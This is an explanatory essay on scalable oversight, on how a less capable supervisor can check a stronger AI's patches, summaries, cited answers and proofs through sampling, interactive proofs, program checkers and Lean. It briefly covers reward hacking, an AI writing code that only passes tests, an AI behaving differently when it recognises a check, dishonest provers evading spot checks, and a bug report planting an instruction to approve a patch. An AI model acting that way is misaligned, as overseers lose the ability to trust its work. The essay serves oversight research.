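# Checking the outputs of a more capable AI: what a weaker supervisor can and cannot catch

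## The supervisor, the system and the check

Output checking is a way of supervising an AI system in which a person or another model, called the supervisor, judges what the system produces without redoing the work. The system is usually a large language model, and it often runs as an agent that opens files, executes commands and may work for hours before handing anything over. Supervision is fairly easy when the supervisor is better at the task, as when a teacher marks sums, but it is harder when the system is better than the person who has to approve the result. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that aim to keep supervision reliable in the harder case. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

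The problem is already a practical one in software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company does not define a "contribution" and that no third party has verified the internal records behind the figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes human code review as a new bottleneck. Reviewers elsewhere report similar trouble. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who had worked as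 developers before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the changes awaiting review, and 22% found it easier.

### A patch for a large program

Suppose a user reports a bug in a program of several million lines. An AI system receives the report, searches the code, runs some tests and returns a patch, a 300-line file of changes to the program. A supervisor must decide whether to accept the patch. She knows the programming language and what the program is for, but she has never worked on the part it changes and could not have written the patch herself.

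Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, one of whom described an AI-written patch that fixed the intended problem but would also have damaged the way everyone views their mail nearly all of the time. The team realised this only after the patch had gone into the codebase.

Let x be the input, meaning everything the system received for the task: the bug report, the program's code, its documentation and tests, and any instructions. Let y be the output, here the patch. U(x, y) is the true value of answering x with y. It depends on whether the bug is gone, whether anything else broke, whether the next engineer can work with the code, and whether an attacker will find a security flaw in it two years from now. Nobody can compute U directly, because it depends partly on distant parts of the program and partly on future events. The supervisor instead computes B(x, y), a score that stands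 in for U. B can be a number, a yes or no, or a judgment that one patch is better than another.

The letters come from jessicat's 2016 wiki entry *Informed oversight*, in which an overseer B rewards an agent's action y with the score B(y) and wants the agent to maximise U(y). That entry has no separate x, and its overseer is the stronger party. Writing x out shows a problem for a weaker supervisor, whose score can reflect only the parts of the input she took into account, even though the true value may depend on any part of it.

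B and U will differ on most patches, and most of the differences are harmless. For example, a patch with clumsy variable names is worth less than a tidy one, but the program still works. An unacceptable output is one that must not be used at all, such as a patch that lets strangers read other people's mail. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes an unacceptable output.

### Four ways to assess the work

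The supervisor can judge the output, follow the reasoning behind it, redo the work, or wait for the consequences. People use words like "review" and "verification" for all of these, although they differ a good deal in the time and effort they take and what they can reveal.

Judging the output means reading the 300 lines, comparing them with the bug report, running the program's tests and perhaps trying the case that the user complained about. In the discussion under Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), one participant explains that to review an AI's bug fix, a person has to understand some parts of the codebase, the tests that the AI added and what the change was supposed to do. She has to understand the problem well enough to say how good the proposed fix is, but she doesn't have to know the best possible fix. The case for output checks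 depends on the fact that judging a fix requires less understanding than finding the best one.

Following the reasoning means reading how the system arrived at the patch. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, and an agent also leaves a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. This record can show things the patch does not, such as that the system tried a proper repair, failed, and then wrote code that does little more than pass the tests. It can also be many times longer than the patch. Judging the reasoning doesn't establish whether the patch is sound, since careful reasoning sometimes leads to a broken patch and a muddled search may find one that works.

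To redo the work, the supervisor would write her own patch from the bug report and compare it with the system's. Husain (2026), in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, describes this as the worst case for someone who has to verify an AI's output, because it uses up the labour the AI was supposed to save. The supervisor in the example cannot write the patch herself. Even if she could, a difference between her patch and the system's would not prove that the system's was wrong, because two correct patches for the same bug may have hardly a line in common. The method works better for a sum, where there is one right answer.

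The remaining option is to install the patch and see whether anyone complains. Economists who study contracts often assume a similar arrangement, in which the employer can't observe what the worker does and so pays according to results. Supervising by results is reasonable when failures show up quickly and somebody can reverse them. The mail fault was discovered this way. But a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, which is too late to protect the people whose mail was in the program.

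Checking an output overlaps with observing its consequences, examining how it was produced and redoing the work. When the supervisor runs the patch in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the program where it can do no damage, she sees a few of its consequences early and at little risk, and can use them as evidence in her check. If ten lines puzzle her, she may look up in the log why they are there or try to write them herself. The check still takes little effort as long as she does this for only ten of the 300 lines.

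### Gate and training signal

The supervisor can use a score as a gate by setting a threshold t and accepting the patch only if B(x, y) is at least t. Google uses a gate of this kind for AI-generated code, which engineers have to approve, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). An AI can also act as the gatekeeper. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can enter the codebase. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, though a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. A gate can also apply to a whole system. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*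 suggests collecting two sets of human judgements, one with AI assistance and one without, and deploying a system only if both sets favour its safety.

The same score can serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the system produce many outputs, scores them, and adjusts the system so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to use the patches the system writes during training, since their purpose is to shape later ones. Developers commonly rely on both uses in turn. *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding* describes current practice, in which people or AI assistants label behaviour as good or bad during training and researchers test the model for unwanted behaviour afterwards. The reference page *Scalable Oversight*, which Lukas Finnveden last edited in April 2026, gives the field two aims, to make outputs easier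 for people to evaluate and to provide a training signal that resists reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the score's designer did not intend.

A check can be good enough to use as a gate but not as a training signal. In an invented example, a supervisor scores three patches for the same bug, and any patch with a true value below 0.5 is unacceptable. A clean repair has a true value of 0.9, and she scores it 0.7. A clumsy repair with a very confident description is worth 0.6, but she likes the description and gives it 0.8. A patch that removes a permission check is worth 0.1, and she gives it 0.2. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 on her scores admits the two usable patches and stops the dangerous one. But training the system on the same scores would push it towards clumsy repairs with confident descriptions, because she scored that patch highest.

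If a supervisor instead adds 0.5 to the true value of every patch, she still ranks the patches correctly, so training on her scores would favour the clean repair. But the patch without the permission check now scores 0.6 and passes the gate. Training depends on putting the outputs in the right order, while a gate depends on putting each one on the correct side of a threshold. Mistakes in training also spread further, because a system that has learned from a bad score may write many more patches of the same sort, whereas one false acceptance at a gate puts one bad patch into the program.

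### What "less capable" can mean

The capability gap is how much better the system is than the supervisor at the task. It can have several parts, because a supervisor can fall short in knowledge, skill, time or access to the facts, and what helps with one of these may not help with another.

Suppose she doesn't know that a function the patch changes also runs whenever someone opens a message. Newman and colleagues heard of changes like this, which pass their tests and fix the local fault but cause harm elsewhere, where only someone who knows the product would look. She needs information, which can come from documentation, a colleague who knows that part of the program, or an AI assistant. Of the developers who answered the study's question about how they use AI in review, 79% used it to understand the change and guide their reading.

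A lack of skill is harder to fix. The supervisor may have every relevant document and still not understand why two processes in the new code can never end up waiting for each other. She needs somebody to break the argument into steps she can follow, a tool that tests the claim, or an assistant that points to the exact place where the argument fails. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* proposes experiments on tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided people and the general AI systems of the day fail. Researchers can then use the specialists' answers to judge how well the others do with help. These tasks usually test both knowledge and skill, so a good result does not show which of the two the help supplied.

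Shlegeris thinks that the literature gives too little attention to time. In the case he considers central, an AI takes a great many actions, and people would understand any one of them if they investigated it for long enough, but they cannot investigate all of them that thoroughly. A developer therefore has to set a budget of human labour per action, which determines how subtle a fault the reviewers will catch. He expects much of the danger to come from early models that are not far above human ability. He finds it quite plausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected on the budget it would get in practice, but implausible that it would if the project spent all its money examining that action. He grants that this difference disappears for actions so subtle that a single check would cost more than the project has.

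This is an argument about future systems, and no measurement settles it. In ordinary code review, at least, the limit seems to be time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half of the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half of the time. These are self-reports from a single company, with a response rate of 9%.

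More reviewers, or checks that take less work, relieve a shortage of time. But Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, the number of judgements a budget buys, from latency, the delay before each judgement arrives. Latency matters because agents sit idle while they wait. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own staff, AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, including approvals. In *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, Nardo (2026) argues against treating all such tasks as one kind. A reader predicts in a comment on the piece that tasks which are merely expensive to verify will be automated much sooner than the rest.

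The supervisor may also lack access to facts that bear on the value of a patch and cannot be recovered from it, however long or cleverly the supervisor studies it. For example, the system may have found a second fault while searching the code and left it unfixed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named the difficulty of judging an output with all that its producer knew about it the informed oversight problem. The overseer jessicat describes faces this problem even though it is smarter than the agent. The supervisor needs records of what the system read and did, or some other view of how it reached its result.

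In an office, she would ask the author, but that works less well when the author of record is a colleague who passed on what an AI wrote. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24% of respondents said that at least half of the time the author of a change could not explain or justify it, and more of them thought this had become more common since AI-assisted writing than thought it had become less common. A supervisor can also lack information because she is short of time. If she has twenty minutes for the patch, she will leave most of x unopened, and her check cannot use facts in files she has not read.

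## How much of the input a supervisor has to read

How much a supervisor misses by leaving files unopened depends on what is wrong with the patch. She can see some faults from the 300 lines alone, but would miss others even if she read every file the system received. It therefore helps to sort faults by the evidence a supervisor needs to see them. The categories below are made for this purpose and do not come from the literature.

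### Four kinds of fault

Suppose the bug report is about messages with attachments appearing twice in the inbox. The system's patch might contain the password to the mail database, which the system wrote into the code so that its tests would run. The supervisor can see this fault in the patch without reading the bug report or the rest of the program, and a simple scanning tool could find it for her.

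The patch might instead fix a different bug, by removing duplicates from the search results rather than the inbox. The code is correct by itself but doesn't match the bug report, and she sees this as soon as she reads the two together. One page of input is enough here, but other mismatches take more reading. If a page of the documentation forbids calling a certain function while mail is arriving, a patch that does so is faulty, but she will notice only if she reads that page, and she doesn't know in advance which page matters.

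A fault can also lie in how the system made the patch. It may have copied forty lines from another company's program, whose licence does not allow this. The same lines would be acceptable if the system had written them independently, so the supervisor cannot tell whether they were copied by comparing the patch with the bug report. She needs to check the log of what the system opened or search other people's code. Plagiarism is a standard example of this difficulty in theoretical work on informed oversight.

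Finally, the harm may show only in the patch's effects. For example, the patch might change the order in which a function returns messages and break a separate phone notification service that relied on the old order. If the system never received that service's code, reading the whole input would not reveal the problem. The supervisor would have to run the patch with the other service or ask the colleague who maintains it.

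The evidence a supervisor needs to catch the same kind of fault can vary from case to case. She can easily spot copied lines in the patch if they still carry the original programmer's name. She can see that a permission check is missing if she already knows the program; otherwise she would have to read the surrounding code first. Reading more of the input mainly helps her find mismatches between the patch and the input, and how much she must read depends on how widely the evidence is spread.

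### What a random sample can show

The effect of spread is easiest to calculate for data. Suppose the system receives a million records of requests to the mail server and reports that 12% of them came from an outdated phone app. The supervisor can test the claim by drawing records at random and counting. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the risk that the share in a random sample of n records differs from the share in the whole log by e or more. The risk is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to the risk d that she is willing to run, and solving for n, gives

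n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

To be within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, she sets e = 0.05 and d = 0.01 and needs about 1,060 records. The size of the log does not appear in the formula, so the same number would be enough for a log of a billion records. To be within one point, she would need about 26,500.

Now suppose the system also reports that none of the requests was part of a break-in. A single break-in request would make this claim false, but the 1,060 records she reads would include it about 0.1% of the time. Even if she recognises every break-in request she reads, her chance of finding one improves only when there are many.

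| Break-in records among the million | Chance that 1,060 random records include at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

To find a single bad record with 99% probability, she would have to read 990,000 of the million. Sampling is therefore a poor way to check a claim that something never occurs, though it works well for checking a claim about an average. She can improve her chances by looking where a break-in is likely to leave traces, such as the records of administrators' logins. But that relies on her knowledge of break-ins, and an intruder may know where she will look.

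### Proofs that need only part of the input

In this example the supervisor works alone. The system has read all million records and could help her, but she would have to check what it told her. *Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) studies how much an untrusted helper can contribute. A verifier, in the supervisor's role, may look up only a small portion of the input. A prover with access to all of it makes a claim about the input and answers the verifier's questions. The verifier then checks the answers against the entries she looks up.

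If the claim is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts with high probability. If the input is far from every input that would make the claim true, she rejects with high probability, whatever the prover tells her. Distance usually means the share of entries that would have to change. For example, a log is far from clean if a fifth of its records belong to break-ins. But if a log of a million records contains only one such record, it is a millionth away from a clean log, and the verifier may well accept it as clean.

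Program checking, a related line of work, aims at exact verdicts on single answers. But a verifier who cannot read the whole input can generally expect only approximate decisions, as the computer scientist Oded Goldreich points out in his comments on the 2013 paper. Suppose an honest prover would convince the verifier that a certain log is clean. If one record, chosen at random, is then replaced with a break-in, a dishonest prover can behave exactly as if the log were still clean. The verifier can notice the difference only if she looks up the altered record. If she looks up 1,000 of the million records, her chance of doing so is 0.1%, the same as if she had checked a random sample without talking to the prover.

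For claims that tolerate a few exceptions, a prover can save the supervisor a good deal of reading. Rothblum and colleagues proved that this is possible for every problem in a broad class called NC, roughly the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The supervisor reads about √n of the input's n entries, or around 1,000 in a million ignoring constants and smaller factors, and exchanges messages of about the same total length with the prover. For some problems in this class, no protocol with only two rounds of messages can bring both the number of entries read and the total message length below about √n.

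A claim about a share, like the 12% above, needs even fewer look-ups. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers a company that publishes a figure for its model, such as the rate of harmful answers, and an auditor who doesn't trust the company. Let g be the gap between an error in the figure that the auditor would tolerate and one that she wants to catch. The number of answers she has to evaluate grows with 1/g² if she works alone, but only with 1/g if the company helps. For a gap of 5 percentage points, she would evaluate some multiple of 20 answers with the company's help, instead of some multiple of 400.

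In the simplest procedure, the auditor picks about 1/g² cases at random and the company marks each one as harmful or harmless. She checks that the average of the marks matches the published figure, then marks a few of the cases herself. A company whose figure is badly wrong has to falsify many marks to make the average match, so a few spot checks will probably expose it. For instance, if 5% of the marks are false, 90 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

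The procedure has conditions that would matter in a real audit. When the cases come from real use, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them herself, even though she evaluates only a few. The company must not be able to change the model after it learns which cases she drew. The two sides also have to mark cases in much the same way, which is hard when they are judging whether an answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues subtract twice the average disagreement from the gap. If the two sides give opposite marks on 2% of the cases, a gap of 5 points shrinks to 1 point, and the auditor's evaluations rise from the order of 20 to the order of 500. Ignoring constant factors, that is about as many as she would need if she worked alone.

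*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses interactive proofs of proximity as part of an AI safety proposal, with the same weakened guarantee. A supervisor reviewing a patch can't yet use any of this directly. The proofs require a precisely stated claim, and "this is a good patch" is not precise. They also require a verifier who judges every entry she looks up correctly, and the supervisor may misread the lines she checks.

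### Summaries of unread books

Researchers have also tried to spare people from reading the input in tasks where nobody can state the claim precisely. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise whole novels. They wanted training judgements that took minutes, but the labellers who supplied them needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary.

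A program cut each book into passages, about 200 on average. The model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. The labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised. Above the lowest level that text consisted of other summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary of the whole book without knowing whether the summaries beneath it were true to the story. One of these small tasks took less than a fiftieth of the time a whole book would have.

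For the final test, the team paid two labellers per book to read the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Some human-written summaries received the same scores, but on average the model did significantly worse than people. Its summaries of whole books also scored well below its work on any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next. The labellers who judged single steps could not have measured that drop, because they had not read the books.

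Some of the errors came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller with the same passage would have had little reason to object. Mystery novels pose a similar problem, since a detail in an early chapter may become important only at the end. Wu and colleagues also describe feelings such as love or resentment that build up through many small details, each too minor to include in its chapter's summary. The final summary can therefore omit a main theme of the book even if no step contains an obvious mistake.

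The team wanted to let labellers go back to the book when the summaries confused them or contradicted each other. It decided against this partly because it would have made the labellers' task harder and partly because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. Current models can take in an entire novel, so they no longer have to work from fragments, but a person who wants to check a summary against the book still has to read for twelve hours.

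### Quotations in place of documents

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tried another way to reduce the reading. Their DeepMind model, GopherCite, answered questions using Google Search and supported each answer with a quotation from a page it had found. The software forced the quotation to match the source word for word, so nobody had to check that it did. Human raters then judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

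The raters saw the quotation and the title of the page it came from, but not the rest of the text. A smaller model, called the reward model, learned to predict the raters' preferences and supplied the scores for training GopherCite. The team also withheld the full documents from the reward model, so that it would base its scores on the same evidence the raters had.

Raters found the answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its answers scored lowest, these figures rose to about 90% and 80% for the rest. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions many of which invite a popular misconception, raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. Other raters, who saw the same answers without the quotations but with lists of correct and incorrect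 replies, judged only 22.2% true and informative.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's advertising slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations were accurate, and raters marked both answers as supported. These errors were partly due to the requirement to quote a source. Few web pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that gave the true answer would have had little to quote.

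A true quotation can also mislead because of what it leaves out. Menick and colleagues mention an answer that cites one study and omits several others that failed to replicate it. Suppose, similarly, that the system's patch removes a permission check, and the system supports the change by quoting the documentation, "This function may run without a permission check." The documentation does contain that sentence, but the next sentence limits this to the administrators' own tools. The supervisor can confirm that the quotation is genuine and that it supports the change, and still approve a patch that lets strangers read other people's mail.

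The supervisor checking the server log drew her 1,060 records at random, so a dishonest system could not steer her towards the harmless ones. GopherCite, by contrast, selected its own evidence, and its training rewarded quotations that convinced the raters. For some claims, no quotation would be enough. Menick and colleagues give the example of a claim about how many Wikipedia articles on plants contain the word "foam", which a random sample of articles could test quite easily. AI search products now commonly attach links to their answers, and a reader who follows a link can at least see the sentences around a quotation, but not the pages that the system found and left out.

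### The case for reading little

These failures have to be weighed against the drawbacks of reading everything. A large one is the time it takes, but there are reasons to limit a supervisor's reading even when time is plentiful.

A supervisor who reads everything the system read may make the same mistakes. If the documentation wrongly describes a function as safe, both the system and the supervisor may rely on that description. A colleague who runs the patch without reading the documentation does not start out believing the function is safe. This independence is useful only if the colleague has other evidence, such as the result of the run.

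The input may also contain text written to manipulate its reader. A bug report from a stranger could include an instruction to any AI model to approve the patch. An AI supervisor that reads the whole report sees the same instruction as the system did, and both may follow it. If the supervisor reads only the patch, it won't see the instruction unless the system copies it into the patch.

Christiano addressed this danger in *Universality and security amplification*. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively, and he assumes that attacks have some minimum complexity. He hopes that a group could break a large question into pieces simpler than that, so that no member would see enough to be at risk. Alignment researchers call a member of such a group a low-bandwidth overseer. She handles only inputs from a small, fixed set and passes other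 material along without looking at it, whereas a high-bandwidth overseer reads as much as she can in the time available. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller set corresponds to phrases of two words and the larger to phrases of about seven.

An overseer who sees only two words at a time can use very little of what people know when they see a whole task. Someone could even write down her response to every possible input in advance and use the list instead of her. The proposal therefore depends on people finding ways to split difficult tasks into tiny pieces without losing what matters. Wu and colleagues had trouble with this on passages of several hundred words, where the model mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal. Low-bandwidth oversight also doesn't reduce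 the total amount of reading, since the group may still read the whole input between them.

In 2026 work on classifiers, models that screen a chatbot's answers for dangerous content, Anthropic found that judging an answer together with the conversation that led to it stops attacks that get past a classifier that sees only the answer.

For the patch, the supervisor should probably start with the bug report and the 300 lines, then open other files as questions arise. She can use the system's quotations to navigate the files, provided she also reads the text around them and chooses some files the system did not mention. If she relies on an AI assistant for the wider reading, she should keep in mind that something in those files may have misled it. These steps will not reliably find a fault that could be anywhere in several million lines and is unacceptable even once. For that she needs a test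 that detects the fault wherever it is, such as running the program and having a stranger try to open someone else's mail.

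## When checking is easier than producing

Some tests detect a fault wherever it is and still take much less effort than the work they test. The usual argument for output checks generalises from such cases. Many tasks have answers that are hard to find but easy to confirm. Since the supervisor only needs to confirm the system's answer, she may be able to supervise work she could never have done herself.

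Even if many tasks are easier to check than to do, the ones people want to hand to AI systems may not be. And what a supervisor can confirm about an answer may not be what she needs to know. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, gives an example from university mathematics. Examiners used to treat a correctly worked integral as evidence that the student understood integration, and marking it took little time. Now that an AI can supply the working, examiners can still confirm the answer, but it is much weaker evidence of what the student understands.

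### What P ≠ NP would show

Mathematics has the clearest examples of answers that are easy to check. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can confirm in a split second that they are right. A person who can't solve a differential equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. For some problems about finding the best arrangement, a large computer can produce a certificate that no better arrangement exists, and a phone could check it.

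Computer scientists group yes-or-no questions of this kind in a class called NP. A question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, a university may want to know whether it can fit its exams into ten time slots so that no student has two exams at once. A timetable that works is evidence for a yes, and a clerk can check it by going through the students one by one.

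The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without any evidence. Everything in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. This would mean that for some questions in NP, no method can quickly answer every case. The exam question, for any number of exams and students, would be one of them.

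A proof would give only limited support to the argument for output checks, because it would concern the hardest cases, and a real university's timetable might be easy to find. It also wouldn't show how to confirm a "no". If the system reports that no timetable works, the clerk has no timetable to check. Cook points out that it is usually harder to certify that a problem has no solution, because it is difficult to know whether one has looked hard enough.

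John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more basic objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would mean only that some of these problems are hard to solve. It wouldn't tell us whether a bug fix in a mail program is easy to check.

### Checking a matrix product

Where a quick check exists, it can save a lot of work. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised one for the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method combines every row of a matrix A with every column of a matrix B. If both have n rows and n columns, this takes about n³ operations, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one.

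The system returns a matrix C and claims that C = AB. The supervisor tosses a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r and then A by the result to get A(Br), and she also multiplies C by r. If C is correct, the two resulting lists are identical, so any difference between them shows that C is wrong.

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the supervisor gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so she catches the error. With r = (1, 0), she gets (19, 43) both times and misses it. The list (1, 1) would also expose the error and (0, 0) would not, so her chance of catching it in one trial is 1/2.

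A wrong C passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. C passes the trial only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr equals d·rⱼ plus a sum that does not depend on rⱼ, the j-th number in the list. Whatever the other numbers in the list are, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry i by d, so at most one of the two values makes it zero, and a coin flip decides which value rⱼ takes. The probability that a wrong C passes k independent trials is therefore at most 1/2ᵏ.

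Each trial involves three multiplications of a matrix by a list, each taking n² operations. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million operations per trial and 60 million for twenty trials, while the schoolbook product takes a billion. A wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all twenty. The saving in operations grows with the size of the matrices, from a factor of about 17 at n = 1,000 to about 170 at n = 10,000.

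The supervisor reads all the input but repeats none of the work. Recomputing a random sample of the entries in C would probably miss a single wrong one, just as a sample of the server log would probably miss a single break-in. Freivalds' test almost always catches the error, because multiplying by r mixes entries from the whole matrix into every trial. She must toss the coins after she receives C, because a system that knew all twenty lists beforehand could easily construct a wrong matrix that passed.

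### Using a program to check itself

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) defines tests like this one in general terms. A program checker receives a program and one input. If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer with high probability. If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker reports a fault with high probability. If the answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may accept the answer or report a fault.

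The checker can also ask the program further questions, which can help when an answer comes without evidence. Suppose a program compares two computer networks and reports that no renaming of the machines would turn one into the other. No known type of short certificate can prove every true claim of this sort. The checker can instead toss a coin to choose one of the networks, rename its machines at random, and ask the program whether the result matches the first network.

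If the networks differ, a correct program can always tell which one the checker chose. If they are the same network under different names, the renamed copy reveals nothing about the coin, so the program can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The checker can thus use a skill it lacks without having to trust the program that has it.

A grant summary on Grantome contrasts program checking with formal program verification, which establishes before a program runs that it will be correct on all inputs. The difference matters for the patch to the mail program, since the patch is itself part of a program. A checker could examine each inbox for duplicate messages before a user sees it, regardless of how the patch removes them. That would catch the reported bug whenever it came back, but would not show that the patch is safe in other respects.

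Blum and Kannan also assume that the program stays the same while the checker questions it. An AI system might recognise a test and answer it differently from an ordinary request. Recognising the test would not help the system in the network example, since it still couldn't tell how the coin fell, but some other checkers depend on the assumption.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof comes close to the ideal case for a weaker supervisor. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and axioms, however long the proof is and whoever found it. Someone who couldn't follow a page of the argument can rely on the result, provided the kernel works correctly and the author has not added a convenient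 axiom or left a gap. Lean marks gaps with the word "sorry", so they are easy to find.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, is that for every number N there are two primes larger than N that differ by 2. If someone mistakenly writes "there is a number N" instead of "for every number N", the primes 3 and 5 prove the statement, with N = 1. Lean would correctly accept this proof, although the conjecture remains open. A person with some knowledge of the subject has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question.

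OpenAI checked the mathematics its models produced in 2026 in several ways. In February it published attempts at ten research problems without Lean proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) concedes that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct but rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI reported that, in May, outside mathematicians checked a model's disproof of a geometry conjecture and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

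Ten more results followed in August, this time with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry" (Quartz, 2026). The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the results might still not prove what OpenAI said they proved. A mathematician can settle that by focusing on the formal statements and the definitions they use, which is much less work than checking the argument in a 249-page manuscript.

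On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

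*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. This is unsurprising, because Lean's kernel rejects a proof in which a wrong sign breaks a step. It is only weak evidence that all the formalised results are sound, since any remaining faults would mostly be in the statements, which a mathematician has to check. The results that OpenAI formalised first may also have been simpler than the others.

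Mathematicians' reactions varied with the manuscripts they read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that lacked a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

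Some manuscripts were hard to check because they were hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee, describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Lee also consulted GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, and it dismissed at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. That doesn't show the result is wrong, because the model might have failed to follow a correct proof. A Lean proof would let Lee's colleague confirm the result without understanding the manuscript, but it would teach him little about why the result is true.

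One of the October manuscripts claims a method for multiplying n × n matrices in which the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.25, though nobody had found a case in which it was faster in practice. If a computer used this method to multiply two matrices, the supervisor could check the product with Freivalds' test without reading the manuscript. But the claim about speed covers matrices of every size, so she needs the proof to confirm it and cannot rely on checking products.

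Formalisation takes work too, although an AI can do much of it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's account of its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said its model needed about 88 hours to develop the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, a library of formal mathematics, AI contributors write all of the library, while people direct and review the plans for what it should contain.

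### A program that halts

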